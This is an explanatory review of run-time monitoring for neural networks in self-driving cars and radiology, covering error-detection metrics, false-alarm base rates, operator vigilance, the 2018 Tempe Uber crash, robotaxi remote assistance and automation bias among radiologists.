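# Run-time monitors for neural networks in use: human observation, system-level monitoring and checks by several networks

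## What a run-time monitor does and how it is scored

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. Engineers collect many inputs with the right answers, such as camera images with every pedestrian marked, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. A car or hospital system that uses a neural network also contains ordinary software, so the part whose behaviour came from data is called the *learned component*. A *run-time monitor* is a person or mechanism that watches this component while the system is in use and accepts or rejects what it does. The monitored network is called the *primary network*.

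Monitors are necessary because a network produces an answer for every input, even when none of its possible answers is right. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a picture of an airplane "cat" or "dog". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may even do so with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) call a confident wrong output a silent failure when no crash, exception or error code alerts the rest of the system. Glare or a half-hidden pedestrian can degrade a network's output without triggering any of the diagnostics built for conventional software.

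Most networks attach a confidence score to each answer, so a simple monitor can ignore answers with low scores. This works only as far as the scores match how often the answers are right. In a well-calibrated network, answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Earlier image networks typically gave scores that were too high, especially on images unlike their training data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that this has partly reversed. Three newer networks gave scores that were on the whole too low on familiar images, and their calibration held up better on altered ones. These results came from large collections of web photographs and carried over poorly to four sets of medical images. Calibration is also only an average, so even a perfectly calibrated network is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives at 95% confidence, and the scores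 cannot show which ones.

Before release, developers usually test a network on data held out from the same collection they trained it on. The test score therefore describes performance on similar data. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub argue in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) that it is a poor guide to what a robot will do in surroundings that the collection left out. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues add in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that testing is limited because a network has no written specification to test against, engineers can rarely trace why it gave a particular answer, and images vary in too many ways for any test set to cover them.

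*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring as testing that continues once a system is in use. This testing is harder because the right answers are usually missing. For example, nobody has labelled the image that a car's camera took a tenth of a second ago. Every run-time monitor therefore has to rely on some substitute for the right answer.

### Who or what does the watching

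In *human observation*, the substitute is a person's own judgement. A safety driver watches the road and the car continuously and takes the wheel when something looks wrong. A radiologist views each scan alongside the network's finding and decides what goes into the report. Both can usually correct the errors they notice.

A *system-level monitor* automatically judges something larger than a single network output. It may check the behaviour of the whole machine against a rule. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a mobile robot must not hit anyone, so the monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects. Such a check can run many times a second, and control software acts on the result. Other system-level monitors look across many cases for *drift*, a change over time in the inputs or in the network's accuracy. For instance,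 after a hospital replaces its scanners, the share of positive results might rise gradually over the following weeks. This kind of verdict does not concern a particular patient, and it comes after the fact. It goes to engineers or managers, who may retrain the network or withdraw it.

A *per-input check* automatically assesses the primary network's output for a single input, such as an image, and can do so before anyone uses that output. Some checks examine the input itself or the primary network's internal activity. Others use a *panel*, a set of further networks that do the same task, and can raise an alarm when the panel disagrees with the primary network. A panel is useful only if its members err on different inputs. When several supposedly separate networks or monitors err on the same input, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*, their agreement is misleading evidence that the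 output is correct.

Radiology is one field where these methods are used unevenly. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that hospitals that monitor their AI tools mostly do so retrospectively and on small samples, because radiologists have to label the cases by hand. Doctors must judge without help whether to trust the AI's result on each new scan. The paper's panel of five networks is meant to help them do this for brain scans.

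An alarm is useful only if the system responds to it. This response is called the *fallback*, and it can be to hand over to a person, switch to a simpler controller, stop, or withhold the result. Yang and Wang sort fallbacks by how much of the service they preserve. A fail-safe response brings the machine to a state of minimal risk, such as a controlled emergency stop. A fail-operational response switches to a backup that keeps the machine working, ideally a simple controller with no learned component. A fail-degraded response continues more cautiously, at lower speed and with a longer following distance. The choice of fallback largely determines how disruptive a mistaken alarm is.

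### Three sets of inputs

Researchers have disagreed about what a monitor should reject. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trace the disagreement to three sets of inputs that different research communities have treated as safe.

- The *operating domain* covers the conditions for which the makers designed the system: certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Standards call it the operational design domain, or ODD.
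- The in-distribution set contains inputs that resemble the training data. Anything else is an *out-of-distribution input*.
- The *model scope* contains the inputs that this particular network handles correctly. Another network trained for the same task will have a different scope.

Engineers can describe the operating domain at least roughly and estimate the in-distribution set from the training data. The model scope matters most for safety, but they cannot determine it in advance because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input.

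Suppose the makers of a car's pedestrian-detection network approve it for city streets in daylight and train it on pictures from one summer. Daytime images of people in heavy coats in December are inside the operating domain but outside the training distribution, and the network may well get them right. After dark, the car is outside its operating domain, but the network may still get many images right. On a bright July afternoon, well inside both the domain and the distribution, it can miss a pedestrian for no reason that anyone can reconstruct. Training data can also fall outside the operating domain. In the runway-detection study by Dario and colleagues, only about 64% of the training images were inside it.

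*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measures both mismatches in a standard network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, but raising the brightness one step cut its accuracy to 80.4%. If those brightened images count as out-of-distribution, a monitor that rejects them all discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. Training images are as familiar as any input can be, yet the network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 it was trained on.

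They then asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which images they had added from elsewhere. The most favourable case for this detector is novelty, where the added images belong to none of the network's classes, so every answer the network gives for them must be wrong. Even there, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most trials, because the network made those errors on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and on images an attacker had manipulated.

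That 7% probably makes the method look better than it is. The figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and in ordinary use there may be few. Suppose one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, and the network gets 6.3% of the rest wrong, as this one did on ordinary test images. Unfamiliar inputs then account for about one error in seven, and even a perfect detector of them would miss the other six. Real detectors also miss many unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested detectors that rely on the network's own confidence and set them to accept 95% of familiar images; on average, they also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

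Guérin and colleagues concluded that a monitor should be judged only on whether it detects the network's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, that a good monitor rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input resembles the training data. This seems right for scoring, but the other two sets are still useful. Outside the operating domain, the makers have no evidence that the network works, so stopping there can be sensible even when the next answer would have been correct. Ferreira and colleagues also recommend testing a monitor separately on each kind of unusual input that a safety analysis identifies, since it may catch errors in fog but miss them in glare.

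### Scoring an accept-or-reject decision

A monitor, however complex, either accepts or rejects an input, and the primary network's output is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Network wrong** | caught error (safety gain) | missed error (residual hazard) |
| **Network right** | false alarm (availability cost) | normal operation |

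The names in brackets come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a paper from the same French group. Dario and colleagues restate the three measures in a simple form for inputs that arrive one by one. Take n test inputs for which the right answers are available. For each input x, let f(x) be the network's output, y the right answer, and m(x) the monitor's verdict, with 1 for reject and 0 for accept. Then:

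- Safety gain: SG = (number of inputs with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1) / n
- Residual hazard: RH = (number of inputs with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0) / n
- Availability cost: AC = (number of inputs with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1) / n

All three are shares of all inputs. The monitor either catches an error or misses it, so SG + RH is simply the error rate of the primary network, which no monitor can change. *Coverage*, the share of the network's errors that the monitor catches, follows directly:

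coverage = SG / (SG + RH)

Statisticians call this quantity recall or sensitivity. Researchers who study networks that can abstain use "coverage" for nearly the opposite, the portion of inputs on which the monitor raises no alarm. The false-alarm rate is normally the share of *correct* outputs that the monitor rejects, AC / (1 − SG − RH), which is always a little larger than the availability cost.

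A coverage figure means little without a false-alarm figure. A monitor that rejects everything has 100% coverage and no residual hazard, but it makes the system useless. Most automatic monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so their owners can increase coverage by moving the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms.

These formulas also treat every error as equally bad, so reading a 30 speed limit as 20 counts the same as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. The original definitions by Guerin and colleagues are broader. They compare the whole system's safety and its progress on its task with and without the monitor. The two ways of scoring can give very different results. In a driving simulator, the researchers had a pedestrian step out between parked cars in front of a vehicle with an automatic brake, and ran the scene 53 times with various disturbances to the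 camera image. Scored image by image, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, for a coverage of 76%. Scored by accidents, it prevented half of them, and the availability cost rose to 0.800. The availability cost rose because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a single early false alarm lost all the driving that would have followed.

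Safety gain can be negative under the broader definition. Guerin and colleagues also studied a drone that must pick an emergency landing site. If its monitor wrongly rejects a good site and there is no other, the drone comes down by parachute wherever it is.

### Why most alarms can be false

For example, if a primary network errs on 1% of inputs, a monitor might catch 90% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, the network gets 100 wrong and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. In the terms above, SG is 0.9%, RH is 0.1% and AC is 4.95%, and the share of alarms that are real is SG / (SG + AC).

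If the developers improve the network until it errs on one input in a thousand and leave the monitor unchanged, 10,000 inputs produce 10 errors, of which the monitor catches 9. It still flags about 500 correct outputs, so fewer than 2% of the alarms, roughly one in 57, are real. The number of alarms falls only from 585 to about 509, although the network makes a tenth as many errors.

In the second case, a person who assumes that every alarm is false will be right 98% of the time, but will let through every error that the monitor caught. As errors become rarer, the person has almost as many alarms to check but finds fewer errors. For the same reason, a monitor's record in one setting does not transfer to another. In medicine the network's error rate usually depends on *prevalence*, the share of cases that truly have the condition, so the same monitor can be worth its false alarms in an emergency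 department but not in an outpatient clinic.

How much of this is tolerable depends on the fallback. If an alarm asks a radiologist to look at a scan again, one real alarm in seven may be a fair price. If it makes a car brake hard on a clear motorway, the false alarms are themselves a hazard, as Yang and Wang note. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out the break-even point for robot arms whose monitor can stop an attempt and start afresh. In simplified notation, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is

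f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d × S / K]

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches, S the cost saved by stopping a failed attempt early, and K the extra cost of stopping a good one. The first factor is the base rate again: as failures become rarer, the tolerable false-alarm rate shrinks almost in proportion. Failures were not rare in their simulations, where one of the two main robot policies failed on 66 of 481 tasks. Even so, an ideal detector that spotted every failure at once could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3%. One real monitor, tuned to about 5%, made each completed task more expensive than having no monitor at all. Every failure in these simulations was a time-out, so a caught failure saved nothing but time. Where a failure can injure someone, S is far larger and more false alarms are worth bearing.

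It takes many tests to show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough. In the worked example, the rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real, or to about 0.09% with the better network. Yang and Wang ran their own monitor through 100 ordinary driving scenarios in simulation without a false alarm, and calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. By the same method, it would take about 400 runs without a false alarm to show that the rate is at most 0.9%, and about 4,100 to show that it is at most 0.09%.

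## People supervising a machine as it operates

The safety driver of a self-driving car has to keep watching, notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide whether to step in, and then brake or steer. There is little time for this, because a car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second and hard braking takes about two more seconds.

Driving researchers usually measure only the end of this sequence, by sounding an alert and timing how long the driver takes to resume control. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and quicker if the situation was urgent. Without urgency the times vary widely. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph whenever they felt ready, the slowest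 took about 26 seconds and the fastest about 2. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6.1 for those who were reading.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reports a similar figure from a public road in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, alerted its operator that the automated system was about to switch off, and she had control 3 seconds later. About 19 minutes after that, the same car killed a pedestrian while the operator was looking down. This time the car did not alert her until a fifth of a second before the impact.

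Takeover times overstate how well people monitor a machine. They leave out watching for a failure and noticing it, which is the hard part when a network fails silently. They also end when the driver first touches the wheel or pedal, which can happen before the driver understands what is ahead.

### Why attention falls when faults are rare

During the Second World War the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed more targets as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth sat observers in front of a plain dial whose pointer moved one step every second. Now and then it jumped a double step, and the observer had to press a key. In a two-hour session, observers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and they did not recover in the last hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

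Mackworth's observers had no machine to rely on, but participants in a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh did. They steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Constant reliability did not cause other participants to miss faults when they had only the gauges to watch.

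In that last result, people with several tasks moved their attention away from the one that seemed to be working without them. This is fairly sensible and becomes dangerous only when the machine fails. Researchers call it automation complacency. The NTSB lists further evidence from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. People therefore tend to monitor a primary network less well as it becomes more reliable.

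Safety drivers may miss a larger share of signals than the laboratory observers did. Mackworth's observers saw dozens of signals in a session, whereas a safety driver may go for weeks without a dangerous fault. But a road is more interesting than a dial, and a safety driver's own life is at stake, so the laboratory percentages do not carry over directly to driving.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber car was following a test route at about 44 mph under automated control. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's logs and cabin video to reconstruct what happened next.

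| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, registers a new unknown object; software treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted path switches between standing still and driving along the next lane | Looking down |
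| 2.6 to 2.5 | Label becomes "bicycle", at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; a one-second pause in braking begins | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
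| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it relabelled the object. Without those positions it could not work out her speed or direction, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary while she crossed the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

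Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and brake violently. The pause gave the software time to recheck the hazard or the operator time to take over. In effect, Uber relied on the operator to catch real emergencies so that false alarms would interrupt driving less, but the car did not tell the operator when the pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the pause ended, the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

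The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's installation switched them off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. With these systems on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped before hitting it or slowed sharply.

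The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, but the operator had only about one second left when she looked up.

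Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors checked videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

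The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A single crash cannot establish that, since watching television at the wheel is also rule-breaking. However, Uber's occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Under those conditions, some other operators probably took their eyes off the road too.

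There is no good estimate of the share of errors that safety drivers catch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted the reports up to June 2025. In 38 cases a car with a safety driver aboard ran forwards into an object, animal, pedestrian or parked vehicle. In 21 of them the automated system was still driving at impact, so the safety driver had not caught the error. The data do not include crashes that safety drivers prevented, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of errors caught.

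Cars without a safety driver accounted for 5% of the reported light-vehicle crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025, mostly because driverless cars now travel many more miles. People in distant offices now supervise these cars, and their job differs from a safety driver's.

### Remote assistance

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the largest of these operations. When Waymo's driving software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote agent, and it can use or reject the agent's advice. The agents do not watch any car continuously.

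This largely removes the vigilance problem, because the agent has a specific question to answer instead of hours of uneventful road to watch. But agents can help only with difficulties that the software has detected. If the software is confidently wrong, it sends no question. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but still hit a student who was on foot, causing minor injuries. After the collision, according to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

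A person's answer can also lead a machine that has correctly stopped to make a mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary and come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

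All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office surveyed in early 2026 for *Remote Back Seat Operators* said their software would refuse dangerous advice. The senator's staff cite the school bus case as a reason to doubt this. Their doubt seems fair, because software that has to ask whether a bus is loading has little basis for rejecting the answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections and added to the congestion.

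According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's transport regulator, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled the outage for some hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose well above their usual volume and response times lengthened. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary traffic.

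Some later accounts counted the 1,593 stops as a similar number of stranded cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. Its other details are more plausible. It reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which fits Waymo's statement that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on. It also reported that at least three cars obstructed emergency services, and that one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Some robotaxis also blocked others, and Stanford CIS noted that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if agents treat each car as a separate case.

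Each request for confirmation was cautious and reasonable on its own, but hundreds of cars were sending them for the same reason to the same small group of human agents. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes reduce the load on the agents, and the second does so by letting the software take cars through intersections with less human checking.

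### How many people a fleet needs

The number of agents busy at any moment is, on average,

busy agents = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends one request every two hours, and an agent needs 30 seconds to deal with it. That makes 500 requests and 15,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 4.2 people busy. If an event such as a power cut raises the rate to one request per car every two minutes, the fleet sends 30,000 requests an hour, and answering them promptly takes 250 people.

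With an average of 4.2, four people would fall further and further behind, and five would keep up only with delays. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary randomly around 30 seconds, the standard formula for call centres gives an average wait of about 22 seconds with five people on duty and about half a second with eight. A few spare people therefore absorb ordinary fluctuations very well.

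Spare operators help very little in a power cut. The call-centre formula is valid only when cars request help independently of one another, and a power cut makes many of them request it at once. If the company has ten people on duty, more than twice as many as the normal load requires, they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. Each of the 1,000 cars then gets an answer about once every 50 minutes and is stationary for most of that time.

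Waymo said that on 17 February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, an invented figure, those agents could handle at most one request per car every 21 minutes. Whether that leaves a wide margin depends on how often the cars send requests, which neither Waymo nor the other six companies in the survey by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey have disclosed.

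### When the remote person drives

Tesla also lets its remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph. By July 2026 the company had reported three crashes that happened while they were driving. NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) covers one in Austin in January. A safety monitor in the car requested help with navigation, a remote operator took over while the car was stationary, and the car then hit a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) uses Tesla's filings to describe the other two. In July 2025 an operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in May 2026 another hit a tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead end. No one was hurt in the January or May crash.

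A search of the data for remote operators finds only the Houston stump case. It misses the January report, where the field for the type of driver or operator contains "None" and the remote driver appears only in the written narrative. Tesla kept those narratives confidential until May 2026.

The three remote interventions in the crash reports show that taking control can itself be hazardous. All three cars were stationary when they needed help, so leaving them there would have inconvenienced people but avoided the collisions. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, but the reports cover only crashes, so this does not indicate how risky remote driving is. Calculating a rate would require the total number of interventions, which Tesla does not publish.

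Delay is one possible reason for such crashes, though the filings do not list it as a cause. The companies that answered the senator's survey reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and his staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Waymo avoids the problem by not driving its cars remotely. The one exception is a command that moves a stopped car forward a short distance at 2 mph, which the company told Congress it had used only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

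### Cameras, second operators and staffing rules

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a cabin camera system that detects when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, alerts them at once and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the camera begin to address the failures of oversight, but it gave no figures for how much they reduced distraction or sped up responses.

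Uber's later record could not have provided such figures either. The company resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, rewrote the tracking software, removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's brakes switched on, so any improvement would have had several possible causes. The brakes, which work even when nobody is watching the road, are supported by the most direct evidence, from the simulations and the track test.

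There is still a reasonable case for the camera, because it alerts operators when they look away, and the Tempe operator responded to an alert in 3 seconds. But a camera of this kind measures only where the eyes point, so it would not detect a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else.

Rules for remote staff have even less evidence behind them, because few exist. A spring 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance, including for delay, staffing or qualifications. About half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need only a local driving licence. The senator's office has called for a NHTSA investigation and is drafting legislation. In March, Waymo representatives declined to tell San Francisco city supervisors the ratio of remote operators to operating cars, or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

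Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that robotaxis caught in gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July needed towing, and that NHTSA's head had given developers until the end of that month to stop their cars obstructing emergency crews. A staffing rule could help. The more useful kind would set a maximum wait for an answer and require companies to show that, when all the cars in a district need help at once, they can either meet that limit or get the cars out of the road. A fixed number of cars per agent would be the wrong rule, because eight agents in the invented fleet were ample on an ordinary day but far too few in a power cut.

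## Clinicians checking AI results case by case

A radiologist who works with an AI tool must examine every image and write a finding, so there are no uneventful hours in which attention can drift, as a safety driver's does. The danger is that the AI's answer may sway the radiologist, because it is on the screen while they are still deciding. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that recent studies call into question hospitals' hope that the person and the AI will catch each other's errors.

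One reason is *automation bias*, which *Augmentation or erosion?* defines as a tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Keeping people alert does not cure this bias, since a person may look straight at a tumour and still judge it harmless because the software did not mark it. Automation bias can overlap with lapses of attention, as a reader who trusts the AI may also search less.

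### Readers given wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly benign to highly suspicious and helps determine the patient's next steps. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each case. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

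Viewed as monitors of the AI, the inexperienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of its errors and replaced about a fifth of its correct answers with wrong ones. They may have detected somewhat more than a fifth of the errors, because a radiologist can reject one wrong category and then pick another wrong one.

These figures do not apply directly to hospitals. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The readers also saw an AI suggestion for every case, so the experiment could not measure how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms without one.

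Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared the same readers' performance with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

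The false marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these healthy cases unaided and 39% with the AI. The marks carried suspicion scores from 10 to 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that already worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case with three marks, none scored above 35. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area in it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

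The unaided round always came first, so the results could also have arisen because readers became less inclined to recall women for further tests in the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy cases. The study cannot fully separate such a shift from the effect of particular AI errors.

Eye-tracking only weakly supports the idea that readers stopped searching. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 points instead of 14. This difference seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Some readers probably saw the cancer and judged it differently.

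### Novices, experts and missing marks

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study of false AI marks on brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a third experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of a real AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed 36.1% of the altered ratings.

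| | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings when the AI was right, then wrong | 79.7%, 19.8% | 81.3%, 24.8% | 82.3%, 45.5% |
| Aneurysm study: scans with a false mark rated unremarkable, without AI, then with it | 63.3%, 23.3% | 60.0%, 46.7% | 63.3%, 63.3% |
| Pesapane's study: altered ratings followed when the AI came first | 41.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% |

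Experience helped in all three studies, but it fully protected readers only in the aneurysm study. That study had three readers in each group, and Pesapane's had two, so one unusual reader could change the result considerably.

The type of error also matters. Novices are especially vulnerable to false positives. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, they followed wrongly high categories significantly more than either of the other groups. Experienced readers seem to handle false marks better than missing ones. This is plausible, because they can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but have nothing in particular to check when a cancer is left unmarked. However, Taib and colleagues studied only experienced readers, so their results do not show how novices would cope with missing marks.

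Marks also change where people look. In a 2025 study described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. They detected cancer more accurately overall. This shift in attention is a disadvantage when the AI has not marked the cancer.

### Showing how confident the AI is

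Thomas Dratsch has suggested showing radiologists the probability of each AI output as a safeguard, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. They could then rely on an output when its probability is high and ignore it when its probability is low.

A large experiment on how radiologists use such probabilities had discouraging results. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the average opinion of five specialists as the right answer, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

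When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but on average became no more accurate. Seeing the AI's probability helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but this gain was cancelled out because the radiologists did worse when the probability was in the middle of the range.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources. It uses log-odds, which for a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. In simplified notation,

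final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own knowledge. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its output as independent evidence, although they and the AI had examined the same X-ray.

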